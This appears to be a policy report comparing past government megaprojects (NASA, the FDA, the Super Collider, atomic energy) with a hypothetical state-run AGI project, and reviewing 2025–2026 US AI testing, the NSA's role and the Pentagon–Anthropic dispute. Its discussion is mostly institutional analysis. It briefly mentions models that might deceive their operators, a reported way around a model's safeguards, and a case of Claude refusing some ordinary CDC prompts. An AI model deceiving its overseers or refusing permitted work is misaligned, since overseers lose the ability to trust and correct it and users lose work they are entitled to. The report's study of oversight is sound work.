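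The FDA's main advantage was a specific standard that it published before anyone knew the results. NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the booster joints, so Mulloy could dismiss Thiokol's advice as a rule made up the night before. But written rules were not enough by themselves. NASA repeatedly waived its restriction on the O-rings, and it flew every shuttle mission in breach of its own limits on debris strikes. Few people outside the program would have noticed these waivers and breaches, whereas the FDA could not have dropped its two-month rule without the companies, its advisers and the press knowing.

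A classified AGI project would lose most of that protection. Before a training run, it could still write rules for which results would stop a release and give them to a congressional committee and an outside board. Officials who wanted to waive the rules would have to explain themselves to people who had already read them. The board would need access to the test results, because a summary from the project's managers could leave out an important dispute, as the reports to NASA's top officials did.

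The vaccine companies' independence also helped. They wanted the government's money, but they expected to sell vaccines around the world and needed the public's trust. Thiokol, by contrast, depended on NASA for business, and its managers gave way when NASA objected. NASA also built, launched and judged its own program with the help of contractors. A state-run AGI effort would do the same unless the law gave the final decision to someone else.

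It also matters whether managers can offer politicians a smaller achievement on the promised date. The reactor companies could celebrate a test that produced almost no heat, but NASA had no smaller version of a shuttle launch to offer. An AGI laboratory could follow the reactor companies by showing the president a model inside a secure building and releasing it later. This would work only if the model were safe to train and demonstrate, and a successful demonstration could create pressure to release it quickly.

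Officials did not always hurry when delay could do great harm. The FDA waited even though getting vaccines out sooner might have saved thousands of lives, while NASA's managers took risks to meet a Node 2 launch date they would probably miss anyway. The agencies may have acted differently because a slower vaccine would have mostly hurt patients, while a late Node 2 would have hurt NASA itself. If Congress made an AGI project's next budget depend on a launch date, the people responsible for safety would be in the same position as NASA's managers.

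In all five cases, somebody had identified the danger in advance. Thiokol's engineers were worried about a specific seal, and the FDA knew roughly when side effects would appear. AGI testers may have only a vague suspicion as a reason to delay a launch, which would be harder to defend in a meeting than a minimum launch temperature of 53°F.

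## Cases: siting and cancellation of science megaprojects

Politicians with the power to speed up a project can also cancel it. In June 1993 the House voted to cancel the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, one day after keeping NASA's Space Station by a single vote. Congress canceled the collider that October, after the project had spent about $2 billion. Both projects were far over their original budgets, but the station supported more jobs in more places.

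### The contest for the Super Collider

American physicists called for the Superconducting Super Collider in 1983. It would have smashed protons together in a ring more than 50 miles around, at over 20 times the energy of the Tevatron, the leading American machine. They hoped to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theory linked to the origin of mass. President Ronald Reagan endorsed the plan in January 1987, partly to win back the lead in particle physics from CERN, the European laboratory.

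Many scientists wanted to build the Superconducting Super Collider beside Fermilab in Illinois, which already had the Tevatron and an experienced staff. In *A bridge too far*, Riordan (2016) argues that politics ruled this out, because the Energy Department could not give one state a project worth more than $5 billion without a contest. He and his coauthors estimate that building at a new site in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost. The department's own estimates ranged from about $0.5 billion to $1 billion, but left out the value of Fermilab's staff.

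The department published its criteria and ranked them by importance. Bidders also had to provide the land at no cost to the government, according to the National Academies' site report. Twenty-five states submitted 43 proposals. A committee of 21 experts from the National Academies picked the eight best, one of which New York withdrew after local protests. A department task force rated the other seven, and Energy Secretary John Herrington made the final choice.

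On November 10, 1988, two days after George H. W. Bush of Texas won the presidential election, Herrington chose Waxahachie, a town south of Dallas. Texas had promised $1 billion toward construction, although the Senate had voted the year before that the site should be chosen on its quality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to End Bidding War for $4.4-Billion Nuclear Project*. An Illinois senator handed reporters a black-bordered statement calling the choice political, Physics Today reported.

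Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) investigated the complaints. *Site Selection Process for the Department of Energy's Super Collider* (Milans, 1989) reports that GAO's limited analysis gave it no reason to question the choice of Texas, which had the best technical ratings. But GAO found that the department should have told bidders how heavily "regional resources" would count. Officials from four losing states said that if they had known, they might have offered a different site or not bid at all, saving the $700,000 to $2.4 million that a bid cost. The published criteria let the auditors check the department's choice but didn't persuade the losing states that the contest was fair.

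### How the collider lost Congress

The collider lost most of its support in Congress as its price rose, rather than as soon as Texas won the site. Before the site was chosen, a senator told the physicist Steven Weinberg that a hundred senators supported the collider, but that only two would once it had a site. "He wasn't far wrong," Weinberg wrote in an essay quoted by Nanopolitan (2012). But in June 1989, seven months after Texas won, the House rejected a cut to the collider's funds by 330 to 93, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 108*.

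| Year of vote | Latest estimate of total cost | House vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | 93 to cut funds, 330 against |
| 1992 | $8.25 billion | 232 to end the project, 181 against |
| June 1993 | More than $11 billion | 280 to end it, 150 against |
| October 1993 | More than $11 billion | 282 to end it, 143 against |

Delay accounted for more than half of the last increase in the collider's estimated cost. In *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, GAO's Rezendes (1993) added to the department's $8.25 billion estimate $1.2 billion for items the department had left out, such as detectors, and at least $1.6 billion for delay. President Bill Clinton had proposed to lower the annual cost by taking three more years to build the collider. The collider's laboratory calculated that if federal funding never exceeded $550 million a year, overhead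 and inflation would eventually consume most of the money and the machine would never be finished.

Congress also learned of some cost increases late. In July 1991 the project's main contractor signed two magnet contracts for $117 million more than the official estimate allowed. The contractor did not begin formally recording the increase until April 1993, because it had expected to recover the money through later savings.

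Other countries were supposed to contribute $1.7 billion to the Superconducting Super Collider, but by December 1992 they had provided only about $15 million. Reagan had presented the collider as a way to restore American leadership, which gave Europe and Japan little reason to pay for it. A government that justified an AGI project as a race for national dominance would have similar trouble finding partners to share its cost.

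The collider's supporters tried to spread the money around. Research grants went to 90 universities and institutes in about 30 states, but most of the much larger procurement contracts went to just five states, as the historian Daniel Kevles recounts in *Good-bye to the SSC*. Still, a single factory won over Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who opposed the collider until General Dynamics agreed to build magnets in his state. He then became its most important defender. He chaired both the energy committee and the subcommittee that funded the project, and his influence fits Berry and Fowler's finding that subcommittee chairs, unlike ordinary members, can direct money. He helped save the collider in the Senate in 1992 and again in September 1993, but the House continued to oppose it.

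Congress ended the collider project for reasons that had little to do with whether it would work. Most of the House members who changed sides between 1992 and 1993 told the journal *Science* that they were attacking the federal deficit and still approved of the collider, according to *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat*. Sherwood Boehlert, a leading opponent, called the collider "good science" that the country couldn't afford.

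Kevles puts more weight on the end of the Cold War. Senator Dave Durenberger said he would have kept funding the collider if the country had been in a scientific contest with a superpower and the machine had improved national security. An AGI project would have that argument in its favor, so the collider's cancellation is a poor guide to how easily Congress could stop one.

The cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider is evidence against the idea that money already spent makes a project safe. In April 1992, GAO auditors expected continued funding to become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose (*Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider*). Congress canceled the collider 18 months later, with more than 80 percent of the work still to do.

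### The Space Station's one vote

NASA had divided the station among its own centers and several large companies. The Marshall center in Alabama worked with Boeing on the living quarters and laboratory, the Johnson center in Texas with McDonnell Douglas on the frame, and the Lewis center in Ohio with Rocketdyne on the power system. NASA said the contracts would create 12,000 jobs "spread all over the United States", but by its own figures most would be in California, Texas, Alabama and Pennsylvania, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Names Space Station Contractors*. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Representative David Obey called the station "a flying pork machine" with contracts in a majority of congressional districts. By 1993 the station employed 17,000 people and the collider 7,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House Votes Down Super Collider, but Senate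 Could Still Save It* (1993).

On June 23, 1993, the House voted 216 to 215 against an amendment to end the space station. Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 253* records only 211 votes for the amendment, probably because it leaves out delegates from the territories and Washington, DC, who could cast some votes that year. By either count, the station's margin was much smaller than the year before, when it won by 56 votes.

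The roll call in the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993) makes it possible to estimate how much the contracts helped. Two of the three prime contractors had their station work in Southern California, and the state's members voted 33 to 18 to keep the project. Party doesn't explain the difference:

| Share voting to keep the station | California | Rest of the House |
|---|---|---|
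| Democrats | 50% (15 of 30) | 39% (89 of 227) |
| Republicans | 86% (18 of 21) | 62% (94 of 152) |

If California's members had voted like the rest of their parties, the station would have had about eight fewer votes and would have lost. The station contracts may not fully explain their support, since some of them may have wanted to help the state's aerospace industry in general, which was suffering from defense cuts. Members from Alabama, Florida and Texas, where much of the other station work was, supported it almost unanimously.

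Small contracts seem to have won much less support. NASA told Charles Schumer, then a New York representative, that the station provided 153 jobs in his state. He replied that they cost taxpayers $126,666 each and called the station a "boondoggle", according to AIP's *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993). A project with a contract in every district may therefore have less support than a map of its contracts suggests. Giving several big states large shares of the work probably protects a project better than spreading a few jobs everywhere.

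The station had other advantages over the collider. Clinton had ordered a cheaper design, and NASA's administrator made more than 100 calls to wavering members in the 36 hours before the vote. Space exploration was also easier to explain than the Higgs boson. Still, *Looking Back* (1993), an early assessment by the American Institute of Physics, also cited the number and distribution of the station's jobs.

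Dividing the work made the station harder to manage. That same month an expert panel called for a single prime contractor and at least 30 percent fewer staff, to get rid of "redundancies and overlapping responsibilities", according to MIT News' *Space station evaluated by panel*. In an AGI project split this way, a tester's warning might have to pass through a company and two government centers before it reached anyone who could stop a training run. More sites would also mean more people with access to the models and more buildings to secure, giving spies more chances to steal one.

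### Programs that outlive their purpose

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied six federal attempts to develop commercial technology. They argue that a program's politics change as it grows. Early research is cheap and involves few districts, so legislators can judge it mostly on its merits. A large demonstration plant brings contracts and jobs, and managers have a reason to start building one before the research is finished. By the time problems emerge, many legislators have constituents who depend on the spending.

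One case is the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee. A breeder reactor makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, which would be valuable if uranium were scarce. During the 1970s, forecasts of electricity demand fell and uranium began to look plentiful, so the economic case for the plant largely disappeared. Its estimated cost rose from about $400 million to more than $3 billion. President Jimmy Carter tried to cancel it in 1977, but Congress continued to fund it until October 1983. The project had spent about $1.7 billion by then and never produced any power.

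Cohen and Noll judged only one of the six programs, NASA's work on communications satellites, a clear success, and the government ended that one early. Six programs are a small sample. The collider's cancellation two years after the book came out also shows that Congress can stop a large project that is still sound. Clinch River eventually lost its support too, as did most of the federal agencies in Lewis's study. The argument is most convincing about timing, since a program can survive for years after its supporters should have given up on it.

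Continuing Clinch River for six more years wasted money, but the unfinished reactor couldn't hurt anyone. Six more years of training runs in an AGI project would be far more dangerous if safety researchers had already found that the training method produced models nobody could control.

### Where governments put AI

Contests for AI sites have already begun. In 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for up to five "AI gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and €20 billion to help pay for them. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. The Commission did not score these submissions, and they did not commit anyone to build. It assigned the formal selection to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a supercomputing body whose board includes the Commission and national governments. Some governments that vote on the selection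 rules may therefore also be backing bids.

The United States held less of a contest when it chose federal sites for AI data centers. In April 2025 the Energy Department named 16 of its properties as possible locations, citing existing power infrastructure and the chance to get permits quickly. In July it picked four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Donald Trump won all four states in 2024, whereas the longer list included places in Illinois and New York. But the four sites also have a lot of land and a long history of nuclear work, so politics may have had nothing to do with the choice. It is hard to tell, because the department did not publish a ranked comparison like the collider's.

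Private companies are supposed to build and run these American data centers, so the sites don't depend on Congress for construction money every year, as a state-run AGI effort probably would. Such an effort would also have a stronger reason than the collider to use existing laboratories, since building a new site would add delay as well as expense. Legislators from places without those laboratories would then have less reason to support it, and its leaders might have to promise them chip factories, power plants or research centers in return.

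### Duties that disappear with a president

A new government can remove safety rules while keeping the construction plans. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they were training AI models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that many calculations at the time. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter.

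Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order and to undo whatever conflicted with his policy of American AI dominance. Companies no longer had to report under the order, but some of what it had set up survived. Agencies kept their chief AI officers, and new White House guidance in April 2025 still required agencies to manage the risks of their high-impact AI systems. The federal AI testing center also continued, under a new name.

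Biden's January 2025 order to put data centers on federal land, which required developers to bring enough clean power for their sites, had a similar fate. Trump revoked it in July but kept the idea of using federal land, and the Energy Department announced its four sites the next day. Developers and local politicians wanted the land used, while few voters' jobs depended on a reporting duty.

Safety duties would last longer if they were written into law, but a project's testing division might employ a few hundred people at one site while its data centers employed thousands across several states. If Congress had to cut the budget, more members would defend the data centers than the testing division.

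### The dilemma for safety

Spreading a project's contracts across many districts protects careful research from sudden cuts, but it also protects the project from people who have good reasons to stop it. Suppose all 435 members of the House vote on whether to halt an AGI project, and 90% of those with major contracts in their districts vote to keep it, whatever the evidence. Contracts in 243 districts would then be enough to defeat the proposal, even if every other member voted to halt the project.

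| Districts with major contracts | Votes to keep from those districts | Share of other members needed for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | About 62% |
| 200 | 180 | About 84% |

A temporary panic about the deficit or a disputed warning from safety testers would probably not persuade 84% of the uninvolved members. The 90% figure is probably too high, given that a third of California's members voted to end the Space Station. Legislators might also abandon a project they thought could kill their constituents. But the evidence about AGI is likely to be uncertain, and members with thousands of jobs at stake would have a reason to believe the more reassuring experts.

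Congress could weaken this conflict by passing a law that lets a safety board pause training without closing the project. The project would go on paying its staff and local contractors for, say, two years, so members from those districts would lose much less by voting for a pause. Chipmakers would still lose orders, and the guarantee could waste a lot of money if the project deserved to end, but that waste would be acceptable if it made a justified halt much more likely.

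A budget cut that only slowed the project could be worse than either full funding or cancellation. Under such a cut, the collider's managers would have spent a growing share of a capped budget on overhead. An AGI laboratory in the same position would also have to choose between training and testing, and its leaders might protect whichever impressed Congress more.

### After a sudden closure

When Congress canceled the Super Collider, it redirected the $640 million meant for another year of construction to closing out contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*. Four months later, equipment and buildings worth more than $100 million were still at the site. Texas wanted its $440 million back, and nobody could decide what to do with the site until the state and the Energy Department agreed, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

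A delay like that did little harm when the assets were magnets and 15 miles of empty tunnel. An AGI project would also leave behind model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Anyone who copied them could run the model elsewhere. If a state government, a cloud company and a contractor all claimed part of the project, they might argue for months about who owned the weights, and the security staff might look for other jobs in the meantime.

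Deleting the weights would prevent theft but also destroy material researchers need to understand what went wrong. Storing them would require money and guards long after Congress had lost interest. Transferring them to a military agency after a civilian shutdown could give the model to people who wanted to use it as a weapon.

If a state AGI project were cancelled, its staff would scatter quickly. Some particle theorists left physics for Wall Street in the early 1990s because academic jobs were scarce, but AI researchers would probably have offers from companies and foreign governments within days. They would take with them their knowledge of how to build the model. Safety researchers might find it harder to continue their work, because they would lose access to the model and couldn't discuss classified test results with a new employer.

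A project could prepare for cancellation before it trained its first dangerous model. The law creating the project could specify who would take custody of the weights, set aside money to guard them, and require that a small group of testers stay employed until they had documented every serious failure. These provisions would be easiest to pass at the start, when few legislators had project jobs in their districts to protect, but the project's leaders would have little reason to ask for them while they were promising Congress success.

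## Cases: agency rivalry and military use

In 1945, after the army's secret Manhattan Project had made the atomic bomb, Congress had to decide who should take over the project's laboratories and factories. The War Department hoped to keep much of its influence over them in peacetime. In 2026, civilian and security agencies in Washington have competed for control of AI testing, and the Pentagon has tried to punish a company for refusing to allow it two uses of the company's model.

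### Civilian control of atomic energy

War Department lawyers drafted a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It would have given a part-time commission and a full-time administrator wide powers over atomic research. Military officers could have held these posts, and scientists who broke the secrecy rules would have risked long prison sentences. May's committee held one day of hearings and added a second only after protests.

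J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and some other leaders of the wartime research supported the May-Johnson bill at first, because they wanted a law quickly. Many younger scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos opposed it. The army had often barred them from discussing their work with colleagues on other parts of the project, and they expected the bill to make such rules permanent. They lobbied Congress and the newspapers, and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists.

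President Harry Truman dropped his support for the bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that called for five full-time civilian commissioners. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and senators strengthened the military's position in McMahon's bill. Truman signed the final version, the McMahon Act, on August 1, 1946. It let a military committee challenge the civilian commission's decisions and take disagreements to the president, and it required a military officer to run the weapons division. The section of McMahon's bill on the "dissemination" of information became a section on its "control".

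Weapons still took priority. The act put peaceful uses below "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The country had roughly ten bombs when the Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, and about 300 by 1950. The first full-scale American civilian nuclear power plant did not start up until December 1957, and the admiral in charge of the navy's reactor program directed its construction.

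The commission did win some disputes. In 1948 the armed forces asked to take custody of the bombs, and Truman refused. But after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the commission's scientific advisers and most of its commissioners opposed a crash program to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and Truman ordered the work anyway. Both outcomes depended on what the president wanted. The Soviet test would have pushed a commission run by the military to expand too, so nobody can say how many bombs, if any, civilian control prevented.

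### The AI testing center

The federal center that tests AI models also began as a civilian body. The Commerce Department founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reports on the tests or cover other frontier companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

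In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". In fall 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

The center has had trouble keeping leaders. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director. The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and there is still no public explanation.

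In October a White House official said the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director. The official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. In November two former officials described a looser arrangement, in which the center's staff report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Someone from the Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists founded, told the AP that the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy.

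There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a test result, but the arrangement would be a serious weakness in a state-run AGI effort. The president's staff would be promoting the project while supervising the people who tested its models. If the testing center published nothing, outsiders could not tell if a warning had been removed.

### A classified test

In May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order on frontier AI that asked companies to give the government 90 days of access to their most capable models before release. He called off the signing hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, cut the period to 30 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Competition with China thus shortened a safety review even though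 the government had no product to sell.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, got the central role. Under Trump's order, it must develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and the agency may or may not tell the developer how it reached that result. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies can decline to share a model but cannot see or contest the test used to label it.

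The order doesn't mention the Commerce Department's center. Shortly before Trump signed it, the center announced new testing agreements, and officials told it to take the announcement down, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The agreements were with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The center kept some of its work. NIST has a part in designing one of the order's voluntary frameworks, and in October Reuters still described the center as having a role in testing models before deployment.

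However, the government's testing has narrowed. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to security, such as protecting them from attack. Testers could learn from a benchmark of hacking skill that a model would be dangerous if criminals used it, but they would learn little about whether the model might deceive its operators, which is one of the main fears about AGI.

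The NSA also has its own interest in the models it tests, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. The Cairo Review cites reports that the agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that can use a dangerous model itself has good reason to keep it from the public, but much less reason to object to its development.

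The NSA's leaders seem happy to expand, unlike J. Edgar Hoover, who turned down drug cases. In August a senior official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but he did not name the companies taking part in the testing program (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The administration had still not published its testing framework in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

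The Super Intelligence Force, created in October, also put an intelligence official in charge of coordination. Its leader, Jay Clayton, oversees the NSA. Trump wrote that the force's task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). He has also asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. The force is only two months old, so it is too early to judge how its leaders will act when speed and caution conflict.

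### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI could kill without a person making the decision. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

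In fall 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI made it possible to analyze so much information about so many people.

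Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He threatened that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

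Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. The next day, the official who had written the department's risk assessment emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

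The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law for sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25, 2026) |
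| Latest known status | Judge found Anthropic entitled to a permanent injunction | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided on November 20 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The law the department used against Anthropic covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and the department had no evidence that Anthropic would or could do so. After delivering a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see how the military uses it. Lin also ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she accepted that the department is free to choose its AI supplier.

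The appeals court found "ample support" for the department's decision, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court had shown similar deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, one judge in the majority said that a model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. That is true of every frontier model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than others in this respect.

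For now, the department may exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 act. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues for a rehearing on the grounds that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

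### What a state laboratory could have refused

The director of a state laboratory could have given Hegseth the same warning about unreliable weapons, and might have had more influence as a trusted colleague. But if Hegseth or the president had disagreed, they could have overruled or replaced the director. Anthropic owned Claude, had other customers, and could go to court over its own free speech. An agency laboratory would have none of these advantages.

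Staff could resign, or refuse an order that was clearly illegal. Refusal would not have helped much in this case, since the Pentagon asked only for lawful uses and Amodei's complaint was that the law had fallen behind. A laboratory could also train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude would not answer some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A state laboratory's superiors could order a similar change to remove a refusal that its researchers had intended.

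The military used Claude in war even though a private company owned it. Ferren and Nguyen report in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that the Pentagon was using Claude in a targeting system during the conflict with Iran, and kept using it after the designation while struggling to find a replacement. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump imposed the ban. Anthropic's two limits were only promises in a contract, which the company had no technical means to enforce.

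The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument, which is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not a chief executive. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. Still, because of the refusal, Congress and the public learned that the Pentagon wanted no contractual limits beyond the law, and a judge examined the Pentagon's reasons. A similar disagreement inside a state laboratory might have gone no further than a classified memo.

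### Money, secrecy and command

Mission creep toward military work can happen in at least three ways, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

Military funding makes it harder for a laboratory to refuse military requests. The Pentagon is seeking nearly $30 billion for its own AI infrastructure, roughly 3,000 times the testing center's annual budget. If a civilian AGI laboratory received $20 billion a year from Congress and another $10 billion from the military for cyberdefense, its staff and data centers would depend on all $30 billion after a few years. The military could then pressure it to do offensive work without giving an order, because refusing a request could cost the laboratory a third of its budget. Congress could limit this pressure by putting all the laboratory's money in one civilian appropriation, although the committees might then ask for military results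 themselves.

Secrecy rules change who can take part in research and public debate. Under the McMahon Act, information about making bombs or nuclear fuel was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even someone who had never worked for the government. Researchers who wanted to publish had a reason to choose other subjects, and outsiders could not check the work of those who stayed. Many Americans first heard that officials were considering a hydrogen bomb because Edwin Johnson, the senator who had cosponsored the 1945 bill, let it slip on television. A classified AI benchmark could likewise leave most criticism to people with security clearances, many of whom work for the agencies that want to use the models.

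Command authority is the fastest of the three. Truman needed no new funds or secrecy rules to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission on the hydrogen bomb. Hegseth's January 2026 memo made one official's policy a condition for every supplier by telling the department to put "any lawful use" terms in all its AI contracts. Only a law that reserved certain decisions for someone else would protect a laboratory from such an order. A separate budget and full publication would not. Even with such a law, the president would still appoint many of the people who enforced it.

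### The case for security agencies

Security agencies have staff and knowledge that a small civilian center would take years to acquire. Testing whether a model can break into a power grid requires people who know how real attackers do it, and much of that knowledge is classified. Clearances are also slow to get, and Anthropic's clearance to support secret projects took 18 months of vetting. Nguyen, in the essay with Ferren, argues that frontier labs tend to see existential risks everywhere without the experience to judge which ones they can act on, while security officials lack the technical depth to recognize which threats are new. Joint testing could help each group fill the gaps in the other's knowledge.

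White House attention could also help the testing center. Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. Matching the budget of its British counterpart would take only about $70 million more a year, which a president could probably get from Congress easily. A center with enough money and direct access to the president might stop a dangerous release more effectively than an independent one that nobody in power listened to. This benefit depends on the president wanting to hear bad news, and the center would have no protection if that changed.

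The government has cut its cybersecurity workforce heavily, and Ferren suggests that the Treasury got a prominent part in the June order because it was one of the few agencies that still had enough capacity. If so, a civilian agency can lose its role by losing its staff, even if no one plans to militarize AI.

Rivalry between agencies can expose mistakes. If two testing teams each have a 70% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model, and their misses are independent, both would miss it only 9% of the time, compared with 30% for one team alone. The U.S. nuclear weapons program has had a similar arrangement since 1952, when the government opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California. Scientists there and at Los Alamos review each other's work. But the government opened Livermore partly because critics thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly, so the rivalry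 that improved checking also added to the pressure for speed.

Rivalry causes confusion when no one has clear authority. In mid-2026 the administration made Anthropic temporarily suspend access to Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, after learning of a possible way around its safeguards. Amazon, whose cloud service hosts Anthropic's models, had reportedly raised the alarm. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvising a decision, and says it remains unclear who has the authority to delay or restrict a model. An outsider's warning reached people who could act on it, but a company with less access to senior officials than Amazon might have struggled to be heard.

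The 9% figure also holds only if the two teams look for flaws in different ways and can see each other's results. The NSA's hacking benchmark and the Commerce Department's broader tests could complement each other. If both teams answered to the same White House office and used the same classified benchmark, they would tend to miss the same flaws, so a second test would find few new ones and would create false confidence.

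## Budget and audit records: appropriations and contractors

The AI testing center's $10 million and the Pentagon's far larger AI budget both depend on annual votes in Congress. Budget records show what officials asked for, what legislators approved and how much went to contractors. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI-for-science program, by executive order in November 2025. It is a useful case to follow because its director, Darío Gil, has to win money from Congress, as the director of an AGI project would.

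### How Congress funds an agency

The American fiscal year begins on October 1. The president sends Congress a budget request some months earlier, and the House and Senate appropriations committees use it as a starting point for their own bills. Each bill comes with a report explaining what the committee expects agencies to do with the money. The two chambers then have to agree on a single text for the president to sign.

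Annual appropriations bills are often late. When no bill is ready, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which lets agencies keep spending at about the previous year's level but generally stops them from starting anything new. The energy bill for fiscal 2024 became law in March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year. For fiscal 2025, Congress used a continuing resolution for the whole year. The fiscal 2026 bill became law in late January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Fiscal 2027 also began without an enacted bill.

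Late appropriations could hold back safety work in a new AGI project. Suppose the project has $5 billion for training and $100 million for testing in its first year, and Congress wants to raise the testing budget to $400 million in the second. If a continuing resolution covers the first six months of that year, the testers get about $50 million instead of $200 million, while training continues at its old pace. A freeze preserves the project's early spending priorities, so safety staff would need a large budget from the beginning.

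Agencies can also move money after Congress has voted on it, which officials call reprogramming when the money stays within the same account. According to Kuo (2026) in *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop*, the House committee wants the Energy Department to reprogram money only in unforeseen situations, and never to start something new.

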